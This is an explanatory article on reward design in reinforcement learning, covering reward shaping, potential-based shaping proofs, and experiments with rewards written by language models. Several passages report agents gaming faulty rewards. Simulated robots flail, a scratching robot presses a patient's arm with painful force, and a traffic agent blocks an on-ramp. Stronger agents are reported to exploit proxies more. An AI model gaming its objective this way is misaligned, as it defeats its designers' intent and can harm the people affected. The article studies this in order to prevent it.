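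The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry with thirsty or not thirsty. They could have stated the goal directly by giving 1 to the two states in which the agent isn't hungry and 0 to the other two. Every algorithm on offer could learn from that reward. Yet 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to do the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these rewards failed only in the harder arrangements, and 83% of all the rewards worked when the food and water were close together.

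One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 for being both, which they considered the worst. They thought quenching thirst mattered more than satisfying hunger, so they gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The agent's best policy under these rewards was to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states sounds reasonable.

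This happens because the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of Booth and colleagues' two grids. The agent completes the walk without getting thirsty only about 39% of the time ($0.9^9$). If it succeeds, it can eat for about ten steps on average, earning about 10, before it gets thirsty and has to walk nine steps back at −1 each. So even a successful trip earns little, while an agent at the water can earn close to 0.3 per step without risk.

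Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each state was on its own, while only 30% said anything about how the rewards would add up. Adding up the rewards makes it easy to predict both the circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer player, which are easy to miss when asking only whether moving towards a target or touching a ball is good.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works for one learning algorithm works for another. They trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers, each with different settings. The rankings of the rewards at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated, at 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They found similar results when they compared different learning algorithms on 107 rewards that the participants had written. A designer who adjusts a reward until her agent learns well may therefore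 have fitted it to that agent.

They also report that 68% of the participants with a usable reward had overfitted it in this way, because they had tried and rejected another reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. That figure is less telling, because each participant had to submit a reward together with an algorithm and had no reason to care how the reward would do with a different one.

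Two other results from the same experiments favour Sutton and Barto's advice. Of the 5,196 rewards, the best at γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 whenever the agent was hungry and 0.5 whenever it wasn't, regardless of thirst. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards gave 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. These results come from one small game with a known score, in which an agent could find the food by chance, so they are weak evidence about tasks like stacking bricks. But in most real tasks the designer also has to choose far more than four numbers, and could get any of them wrong.

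### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have since handed much of the trial and error to language models. A model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as computer code. The system trains an agent on each reward, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for training a robot to press a button. The robot trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

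The rewards this process produces typically score far better than hand-written ones. To check the quality of the behaviour, two of the researchers watched recordings of the robots, some of which were humanoids meant to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward under the benchmark's hand-written reward. The two researchers judged all 9 unnatural, with the robots flailing about. The researchers then programmed two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much.

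Another robot learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch. It earned a high reward on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Only two people rated the robots, and both co-wrote the paper. They agreed less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether the robot had done the task. For the humanoid robots, though, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

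Both failures would remain if the designer removed every hint about method from these rewards, so they do not come from rewarding a method too much. "Walk" and "crawl" name ways of moving, and somebody who asks for a walking robot cares how it moves as well as whether it moves. The patient's comfort is a result, and the scratching reward left it out or gave it too little weight.

### Stronger agents

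An agent can exploit a faulty reward only if it finds the fault. In the three-state example, an agent that never tries going back from B will go to the goal and appear well behaved. In 2022, researchers tested whether more capable agents do more damage by varying the agent's network size, action precision, observation noise and training time. The more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward but achieved less of what the designer wanted.

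For example, if the designer rewards a high average speed as a proxy for smooth traffic, the agent can raise the average by using the cars it controls to block the on-ramp, so that nobody else joins the motorway. The agent has to be fairly good at controlling traffic to do this.

In some of the 2022 experiments, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour past a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. This makes trial and error unreliable, because a designer who watches a weak agent can approve a reward that a stronger agent will exploit. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often do something like this, since they usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used to test the reward.

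These experiments used agents far smaller than the systems of 2026, and "often" leaves room for exceptions. A more capable agent can also avoid some of these faults. For example, the arm that kept holding its brick would have earned more reward by learning to stack it.

### Is careless shaping to blame?

Defenders of shaping can reply that most of these failures come from carelessly designed bonuses. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the target while still using shaping. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form. In the three-state example, a designer can remove the loop by penalizing the agent for returning to A.

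Shaping has plenty of successes too. Popov and colleagues' arm learned to stack bricks from its normal starting positions only when they rewarded the stages along the way. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used simple bonuses that are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Even in the food and water game, Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 that the best reward for a version without a time limit included a small incentive to drink. The agent received −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both.

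The defenders are right that none of this shows shaping is harmful in itself, but careful shaping seems to be rare. Half of Booth and colleagues' participants got four numbers wrong in a game that didn't need shaping. Of the eight driving papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only two acknowledged using it, and none explained which part of the reward was the goal and which was the hint.

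Without that separation, a designer has no baseline for checking whether the hint has changed the best policy. And if the reward for the goal is faulty, as in the boat race or the driving papers whose rewards penalised crashes too lightly, a hint that leaves the best policy unchanged will only help the agent learn the wrong behaviour faster.

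## When can hints be added to a reward without changing the goal?

The agent in the three-state example looped because it collected a bonus each time it entered B and lost nothing when it went back to A. Ng and colleagues designed a kind of bonus that the agent has to hand back. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, known as its potential, and adds this shaping reward to every move from $s$ to $s'$:

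$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state a score, which she can base on anything she believes about the task, such as how far each square of a maze is from the exit. At each step, she adds the score of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, to the reward and subtracts the score of the state it leaves. If she gives end states a score of 0, the best policies stay the same, even if her beliefs are wrong.

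### Why the best policies stay the same

Suppose the agent makes three moves, from $s_0$ through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. With later rewards discounted as usual, the shaping adds this to its return:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2\,[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The first move adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second takes it away again. The same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which leaves only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. For $T$ moves, the sum is

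$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The scores of the states in between cancel, so the agent can't gain anything by detouring through high-scoring states. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with potential energy in physics, whose change depends only on where a journey starts and ends.

The agent can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because it hasn't acted yet. If the task goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the scores stay within a fixed range, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0. If the episode ends in a state with a score of 0, that term is also 0. In both cases, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from every policy's return. If $\Phi(s_0)$ is 2, three policies with returns of 5, 3 and 1 now have returns of 3, 1 and −1, with the same order and the same gaps between them. Klassen points out that a policy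 close to the best under the shaped reward is therefore also close to the best under the original one.

In the three-state example, suppose the designer chooses $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 0.5$ and $\Phi(G) = 0$, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

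A round trip from A is now worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, and so is any number of round trips. Going to the goal is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before shaping. These values don't depend on the size of the hint. With $\Phi(B) = 100$, the agent gets 90 for entering B and loses 100 for leaving it, and the loop and the goal are still worth 0 and 0.9. An ordinary bonus for entering B made the loop better than the goal once the bonus exceeded about 0.211.

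The same method fixes the chess reward that gave 0.1 for each point of captured material. Assume no discounting, and let $\Phi$ be 0.1 times the points captured so far, dropping to 0 when the game ends. An agent that captures 25 points of material and then loses collects 2.5 during the game, but the drop in $\Phi$ subtracts 2.5 at the end, leaving a total of −1. If the agent instead takes one pawn and gives checkmate, its total is 1.

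Rewarding changes in the score would also have removed the robot arm's incentive to keep holding its brick. If a raised brick scores 0.25 and there is no discounting, the arm gets 0.25 once for lifting the brick and nothing for continuing to hold it.

### Why end states need a score of 0

If the designer stops an episode just after the agent moves from A to B, the agent keeps the 0.45 it received for entering B without taking the penalty for leaving. That may be enough to change the best policy. With $\Phi(B) = 2$ and a limit of three moves, an agent that goes to B, back to A and to B again finishes with about 1.46, while going to the goal is still worth 0.9. The designer can prevent this by counting the score as 0 in whatever state the episode ends, so that the last move into B earns nothing.

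She has to do the same for the goal. The harmful bonus of 0.5 for entering B, with nothing for the other two moves, fits the formula if A and G both score about −2.63 and B scores about −2.37, so the formula alone doesn't rule it out. These scores break the rule because G is an end state and its score isn't 0.

According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking this rule changes what the agent learns. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the scores during training, the designer has to set the final score to 0 because the learning process doesn't guarantee it.

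### Are other bonuses unsafe?

Conversely, Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy for some combination of environment and original reward. They qualify this with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

The converse is consistent with some other bonuses being harmless. A plain bonus for entering B is not potential-based, yet the agent still goes to the goal if the bonus is small enough. But to know how small it must be, the designer has to work out the returns in that environment, whereas she can use a potential without knowing how the environment works.

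The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible, so for all she knows a robot could jump from any square of a grid to any other. Designers usually know more than that, but Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is often still the only addition that is safe in every environment the designer can't rule out. This is true, for example, if she knows that the robot can only move to a neighbouring square but doesn't know where the walls are. Their proof requires that, wherever the robot could end up in either of two squares, it might be able to choose between them by taking different actions.

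### A hint as a first guess

Sutton and Barto advise putting prior knowledge into the initial value function, whereas potential-based shaping changes the reward. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the two methods are equivalent for many learning algorithms.

The proof concerns agents that learn *Q-values*. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. After each move, the agent compares its estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and shifts the estimate by a fraction of the difference. For an agent with potential-based shaping, the difference is

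$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Now take a second agent that gets no shaping reward but starts with every Q-value higher by $\Phi(s)$. If it has the same experience, its difference is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} [Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')] - [Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)]$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action, it can come outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both agents make the same correction after every move, so their estimates stay exactly $\Phi(s)$ apart.

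In the three-state example, suppose all of the shaped agent's Q-values start at 0. Its first move from A to B gives a difference of 0.45, all from the shaping reward. The other agent's Q-values for both actions at B start at 0.5. It receives no reward for the move, but its difference is also 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 because of B's starting value.

The agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values of those available in a state, because adding the same number to all of those values doesn't affect the comparison. Wiewiora notes that nearly all methods in use choose this way, including those that always take the action with the highest value and those that usually take it but occasionally choose at random.

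If the agent keeps its values in a table, the designer can simply write her scores into the table at the start, as Wiewiora recommends. Larger tasks have no table to fill in. For these, Sutton and Barto suggest in section 17.4 of the textbook that the designer add her guess to the learned estimate:

$$\hat v(s, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights that the agent learns, and $v_0(s)$ is the designer's guess. The weights start at 0, so the estimate starts out equal to the guess. Learning then changes the weights to correct the guess where it is wrong, as far as $\mathbf{x}(s)$ allows. If $v_0$ is the same as $\Phi$, the agent updates its weights as it would with potential-based shaping and no guess.

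A hint that is safe in this sense is therefore a starting guess that the agent can revise with experience. The tic-tac-toe designer who raised the starting values of positions with X in the centre by 0.2 could get the same effect by giving those positions a potential of 0.2. The agent would receive 0.2 for taking the centre and have 0.2 subtracted at the end of the game, whether it won or lost.

### Choosing the scores

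The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the three-state example, that means $\Phi(A) = 0.9$, $\Phi(B) = 1$ and $\Phi(G) = 0$. The total reward is then 0 for moving from A to B or from B to G, and −0.19 for going back from B to A. Every good move gets 0 and every mistake gets a negative reward immediately, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. If a designer knew these values, she wouldn't need to train an agent, but she can try to approximate them.

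Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for an agent crossing a grid, with a reward of −1 for each step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent that keeps trying to move towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. They tried both this estimate and half of it as potentials.

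In another version of the grid, the agent has to collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. Ng and colleagues guessed how many steps the whole course would take and divided them evenly among the five stages. If the guess is 50 steps, each flag raises the potential by 10, so the agent earns an extra 10 when it picks one up. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals, but their objection applies to rewards that the agent gets to keep, and here the agent can't gain by collecting flags for their own sake.

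### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only which policies are best, and an agent with limited training time may never find one of them. Suppose a robot is learning to leave a maze, and the designer gives squares higher scores the closer they are to the exit in a straight line. If a corridor ends at a wall just short of the exit, the scores will draw the robot into this dead end, and it will have to go there many times before its estimate of that route's value falls far enough for it to try another. It might have got out sooner without the hint.

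Initial Q-values that are too low can be worse than ones that are too high. If the agent overrates an action, it tries the action, finds it worse than expected and moves on to another. If it underrates an action, it may never try it and so never discover the mistake. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. When the initial Q-values are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. Because shaping is equivalent to choosing initial Q-values, a badly chosen potential can cause the same delays.

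This may help explain a 2025 result that Bahrpeyma reports. Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same constant to every score measurably changed how well shaping worked for agents that used neural networks, even though in theory it should not change which policies are best. In a table, such a constant raises or lowers all the initial values together, which can make the agent more or less willing to explore.

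There is less theory about when a hint helps. Bahrpeyma describes one approach by Laud and DeJong (2003), who measured the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. They showed that when shaping keeps this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment.

### A test on a running robot

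In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with ordinary bonuses on a much harder task than crossing a grid. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run and turn at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. The basic reward included points for matching those speeds and penalties for things like jerky commands, excessive force and falling over.

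Jeon and colleagues then added three hints that encouraged the robot to keep its body upright, keep it about 0.60 metres above the ground, and keep its legs straight and symmetrical. One group of robots received these as ordinary bonuses at every step. Another received them in potential-based form, so that a robot earned reward for improving its posture but not for maintaining it. A third group received only the basic reward. They trained each group ten times and compared the groups on the basic reward alone.

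All three groups reached similar scores. The robots with potential-based hints learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. The clearer difference was in consistency, since the variance in final scores between runs was about half as large:

| Reward | Variance between runs | Average body height |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward with potential-based hints | 0.946 | 0.639 m |
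| Basic reward with ordinary bonuses | 1.905 | 0.596 m |
| Basic reward only | 2.025 | not reported |

The robots' running heights fit the theory. Robots with the ordinary bonus ran almost exactly at the designers' guess of 0.60 metres, while those with the potential-based hint settled about 4 centimetres higher and earned more of the basic reward. However, the robots with ordinary bonuses followed the commanded speeds most closely.

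Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its chosen value to ten times it. This affected the robots with potential-based hints much less than those with ordinary bonuses. When the ordinary bonuses were weighted heavily, the robots earned them at the expense of the basic reward. The bonus for staying upright did the most damage, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

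Potential-based hints are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but in the experiment they still changed which policy the robots reached in a limited amount of training. The robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often failed during turns, while those trained with the hints did not.

Jeon and colleagues found training unstable when they included the discount factor in the shaping reward, so they replaced it with 1 there and went on discounting returns as usual. With that change, the guarantee that shaping leaves the goal unchanged didn't strictly apply. The exact formula can penalise progress. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a move that raises the potential from 10 to 10.05 earns 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05.

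In the three-state example at $\gamma = 0.9$, their change would let the agent keep a small net reward from each round trip, but looping would become the best policy only when $\Phi(B)$ exceeded about 2.11. That threshold is ten times the limit for an ordinary bonus, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is a hundred times the limit. The results come from a single robot design in simulation, but they suggest that the method can make rewards easier to tune even when it doesn't speed up learning much.

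### Scores that change during training

A designer may want to improve her scores as training goes on, or let the agent replace them with its own value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the scores can change at every step without altering the best policies. The agent has to receive the score that the new state has when it arrives, and pay the score that the old state had when it got there:

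$$F_k(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The terms still cancel, because the score added when the agent enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves. If the two differ, the agent can again gain reward by going in a loop. Suppose the agent enters B when its score is 0.5 and receives 0.45. The designer then lowers the score to 0.2 and subtracts only 0.2 when the agent leaves. The round trip is now worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

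Bahrpeyma warns that modern training programs can easily make this mistake. Many of them store old moves and learn from them repeatedly. If a program recalculates the score for arriving in a state but keeps the old score for departing, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current scores avoids this and gives a proper potential-based reward at any one moment. But the rewards for the stored moves then change whenever the scores do, and the theory doesn't establish how well an agent learns under those conditions.

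Devlin and Kudenko's result applies directly if the scores follow a fixed timetable. If they depend on the agent's own estimates or stored experience, Bahrpeyma argues, the guarantee can hold only for an enlarged problem whose state includes those estimates or that experience, not for the original task. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework* is a single-author preprint, and this part of it is an interpretation of earlier theorems.

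### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to score a state. A driving instructor might say "brake here" without being able to score every position of the car. A potential can include this kind of advice if it depends on the action as well as the state, but the agent then needs an extra correction.

In state B of the three-state example, entering the goal is worth 1 and going back is worth 0.81. Suppose the designer recommends the goal by giving that action a potential of 0.5 and the other action 0. Shaping lowers the value of each action by its potential, so the agent learns values of 0.5 for the goal and 0.81 for going back. If it picks the action with the higher learned value, it goes back, despite the hint. To choose correctly, it has to add each action's potential back to its learned value before choosing.

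In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and three colleagues proposed a way to use any advice at all. A person rewards whatever actions she likes, and the agent learns a potential from those rewards while it learns the task. They claimed that if this potential started at 0, the agent could skip the correction. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. The correction has to use the current potential, which is no longer 0 once the agent has started learning. (Harutyunyan is one of the researchers who published the correction.)

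The correction was tested on a grid of four squares with an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal. Agents using the original method never settled on the best route, even when they explored more, but agents using the corrected method did. When the adviser instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. This happens because helpful advice makes the potential, as the method defines it, more and more negative over time. The agent therefore adds back a larger negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

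Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence the agent's choices directly. The agent learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice, and adds them together when it chooses. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the agent relies only on what it has learned about the task. In their tests, agents overcame bad advice and learned faster with good advice, both in a grid of 400 squares and when balancing a pole on a cart.

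These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tuned how quickly the advice faded in each test. In the four-square grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether her advice is good can't make that choice in advance. The agent also needs enough time to find the best policy after the advice is gone.

In some tasks an agent can hardly learn without continuing help. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. Their standard of comparison was an agent with a common bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which has no guarantee and is known to encourage needless risks. They tried to make this bonus safe in several ways, and the existing methods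 did no better than the unsafe bonus:

- One method lets the agent keep its exploration bonuses until the end of the episode and then takes them all back at once. Because of discounting, the final penalty has to be enormous. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. Agents trained this way never scored a point.
- A related method takes each bonus back after a shorter delay. The best delay was a single step, and even then the agents scored significantly less than those with the unsafe bonus.
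- Fading the bonus out, as Behboudian and colleagues had done with advice, worked well at first. Performance then fell sharply as the bonus approached 0 and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues developed a method that adjusts a bonus only when it would change whether an action looks better than the agent's current policy. The agent keeps separate estimates of the points and the bonuses it expects. If an action looks worse than the current policy on points alone but the bonus would make it look better, the method cuts the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good on points but the bonuses would make it look worse, the method raises its bonus. The total bonus can therefore depend on which action the agent takes, which an ordinary potential on states doesn't allow. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because the method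 uses what the agent has learned about its particular environment.

The proof assumes that the agent estimates values accurately and does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Neither is true early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the adjustment in gradually. All three versions they tested beat the older safe methods, but they report a significant advantage over the unsafe bonus only for the gradual one (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence that the guarantee comes with better performance, because the p-value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 and the result is from one game and only one of the three versions.

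## Why do designers still put knowledge into rewards, and where else can it go?

Most designers who add a bonus to a reward know it can backfire. They add it anyway because a sparse reward can leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

### A million episodes or forty guesses

Suppose a task requires 20 binary choices in a row, and only one sequence succeeds. An agent that guesses at random has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance of success in each episode, so its first success takes 1,048,576 episodes on average. If the designer rewards only success, every episode before that earns 0, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one choice to another.

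If the designer also signals each correct choice as the agent makes it, the agent can settle the choices one at a time. A random guess is right half the time, so each choice takes two guesses on average, and a sequence of 20 takes about 40. An agent that infers from a wrong guess that the other option is right needs only about 30. For a sequence of 30 choices, random guessing takes about 60 guesses with these signals and about a billion episodes without them.

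The difference comes from how little information a pass-or-fail reward carries when the agent nearly always fails. If it succeeds with probability $p$, one episode's reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At $p = 0.5$ this is 1 bit, the most it can be. If 1% of attempts succeed, it is about 0.08 bits, because a failure was almost certain anyway and seeing it teaches the agent little. At one success in a million it is about 0.00002 bits. Picking out one sequence from $2^{20}$ takes 20 bits, which at that rate means roughly a million episodes. A reward equal to the number of correct choices would carry about 3.2 bits per episode while the agent guesses at random.

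This example makes hints look more useful than they usually are, for two reasons. First, the designer can signal each correct choice only if she knows the right sequence, and then she could program it directly. In practice she has only a belief about which choices look promising, and a bonus can carry a lot of information about the wrong thing, as the bonus for touching the football did. Second, most tasks have many ways to succeed. If one sequence in a thousand works, random guessing takes about a thousand episodes, which a fast simulator can run quickly.

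The hints that are guaranteed to be safe may also help less than designers would like. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) measures a task's difficulty by the worst-case expected cost of getting from one state to another, and proves that potential-based shaping can change this measure by at most a factor of two. The measure comes from a theory of agents that explore methodically and assume the best about whatever they haven't tried. An agent that explores at random can gain much more from a good hint, but a bad hint can also harm it more.

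### When a limited agent needs a different goal

So far the case for hints is that they save time. A stronger case is that some agents serve their designer better when she rewards them for something other than what she wants, even if they have a long time to learn.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the score by which a designer judges an agent's whole life, which they call fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. They then search at two levels. At the inner level, an agent learns in the ordinary way from one candidate reward. At the outer level, a program tries many candidate rewards and keeps the one whose agents end up with the highest fitness:

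$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $F$ is the fitness function and $h$ is everything that happens when the agent learns from reward $r$ in a randomly drawn environment. Under this formula, $r^*$ need not resemble $F$.

In the food and water game, where fitness is the time the agent spends not hungry, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Only rewards with some incentive to drink beat the best reward that ignored thirst, but a large incentive kept the agent at the water when it should have been eating. Each agent has to learn where the food and water are because their locations change between environments, but the need to drink is constant, so building it into the reward means agents don't have to discover it.

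In a second game, the agent found food by opening boxes. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of more than 54,000 rewards made opening a box attractive in itself, so the agent practised on empty boxes and was ready as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based only on eating could not start learning until step 10,000.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explain this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by arguing that a different reward can make up for something the agent cannot do. They simulated a bird looking for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when standing on it, and can't remember where it has already looked. It plans its moves with a learned model of the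 world that ignores both limitations.

The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a bonus for novelty. The bonus was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so an action it last took two steps ago earned 0.5 and one from a hundred steps ago earned 0.99. The best combination put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty:

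| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Rewarded mostly for novelty | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

When its reward was the designer's own goal, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. The novelty bonus made it travel round the corridors, which is a good way to find worms for a bird that can't remember where it has been. A potential-based shaping reward would not have solved the problem, because it leaves the best plan unchanged in any model of the world, including the bird's faulty one.

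In another experiment, the bird's short way to the worm went through a dark room, where it couldn't tell two neighbouring squares apart. When Sorg and colleagues rewarded it only for eating, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. When they added a penalty for visiting places where its model predicted badly, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895, close to the best possible for an agent that avoids the room. The same reward, with rounded weights, also worked in a grid where a fan blew the bird backwards, giving 0.0801, against 0.0335 when only eating was rewarded.

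These results are strong, but they come from tiny worlds, most of which Sorg and colleagues built to expose a particular weakness. The benefit also disappears in some cases. In a version where the bird could see the worm, it never had to look more than eight steps ahead. For birds that could plan that far, no other reward improved on rewarding only eating. Birds that couldn't plan at all moved at random, so no reward helped them. The birds in between gained from other rewards, in some cases as much as they would have from planning two steps further ahead.

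Sutton and Barto discuss this research in section 17.4 and accept that an agent's goal should sometimes differ from its designer's. In their example, animals can't directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution has given them a liking for certain tastes. They note that such a reward can do harm when an animal's surroundings differ from its ancestors'. For example, a liking for sweetness is useful to an animal that lives on ripe fruit but less useful to a person with easy access to sugary food.

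This contradicts the advice in section 3.2 if that advice covers every agent, however limited. But the outer search still selects rewards by the result the designer wants, so a reward for novelty is kept only if it leads to more worms. A designer who adds a bonus because it sounds sensible hasn't tested it this way. The test requires a measure of fitness and many simulated lifetimes. However, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to improve the reward gradually during a single agent's life.

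The best reward found by the search also suits only a particular agent. If the designer later gives the bird a memory, the novelty bonus no longer helps and may send it down corridors it knows are empty. A designer who replaces her agent with a stronger one should repeat the search or go back to rewarding the result.

### Go, Dota and walking robots

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which played the board game Go, followed Sutton and Barto's advice about as closely as any well-known system. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for capturing stones or surrounding territory. It started from random play and learned by playing against itself. It later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

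Go suits this kind of reward unusually well. Every game has a winner, even between two players who move at random, and an agent that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, so each result carries close to one full bit of information. AlphaGo Zero also used the rules of Go to search ahead before each move, and the search usually found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. The network learned from those moves as well as from the final result, so the designers' knowledge of the rules helped train it at every turn without adding anything to the reward.

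OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game can last 45 minutes and involve thousands of decisions per hero. OpenAI rewarded the agent for winning, but also for gold, experience, health and destroying towers, much like rewarding a chess program for taking pieces. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the reward weights in an appendix and also describes scripted actions, which ordinary code handled so that the agent didn't have to learn them.

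Even with these bonuses, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in 2019. As one precaution, OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's. Otherwise, two copies of the agent playing each other could both have gained reward from a long game in which everybody gathered gold.

OpenAI also trained an agent with rewards only for winning or losing, on a smaller version of the game with one hero on each side. It learned about ten times as slowly and reached the level of a semi-professional, below OpenAI's best agent. The bonuses helped, but an agent can still become strong when it is rewarded only for the result and always plays an opponent of equal skill.

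Rewards with many terms are normal in robotics. According to *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning has become the standard way to control robots with legs or wheels over the past decade. The reward for Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid had several terms even before they added hints. *CycleRL* (2026) uses a composite reward to train a controller for a self-driving bicycle.

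Some of these terms describe results the owner wants, such as motors that don't wear out, while others describe a method. Heim, Ruppert and colleagues, who work on hopping robots, complain in *Shaping in Practice* (2017) that a detailed reward gives up the main attraction of the approach, which is being able to reward a task without specifying the behaviour. They think whether a robot crawls, walks or runs should depend on the situation.

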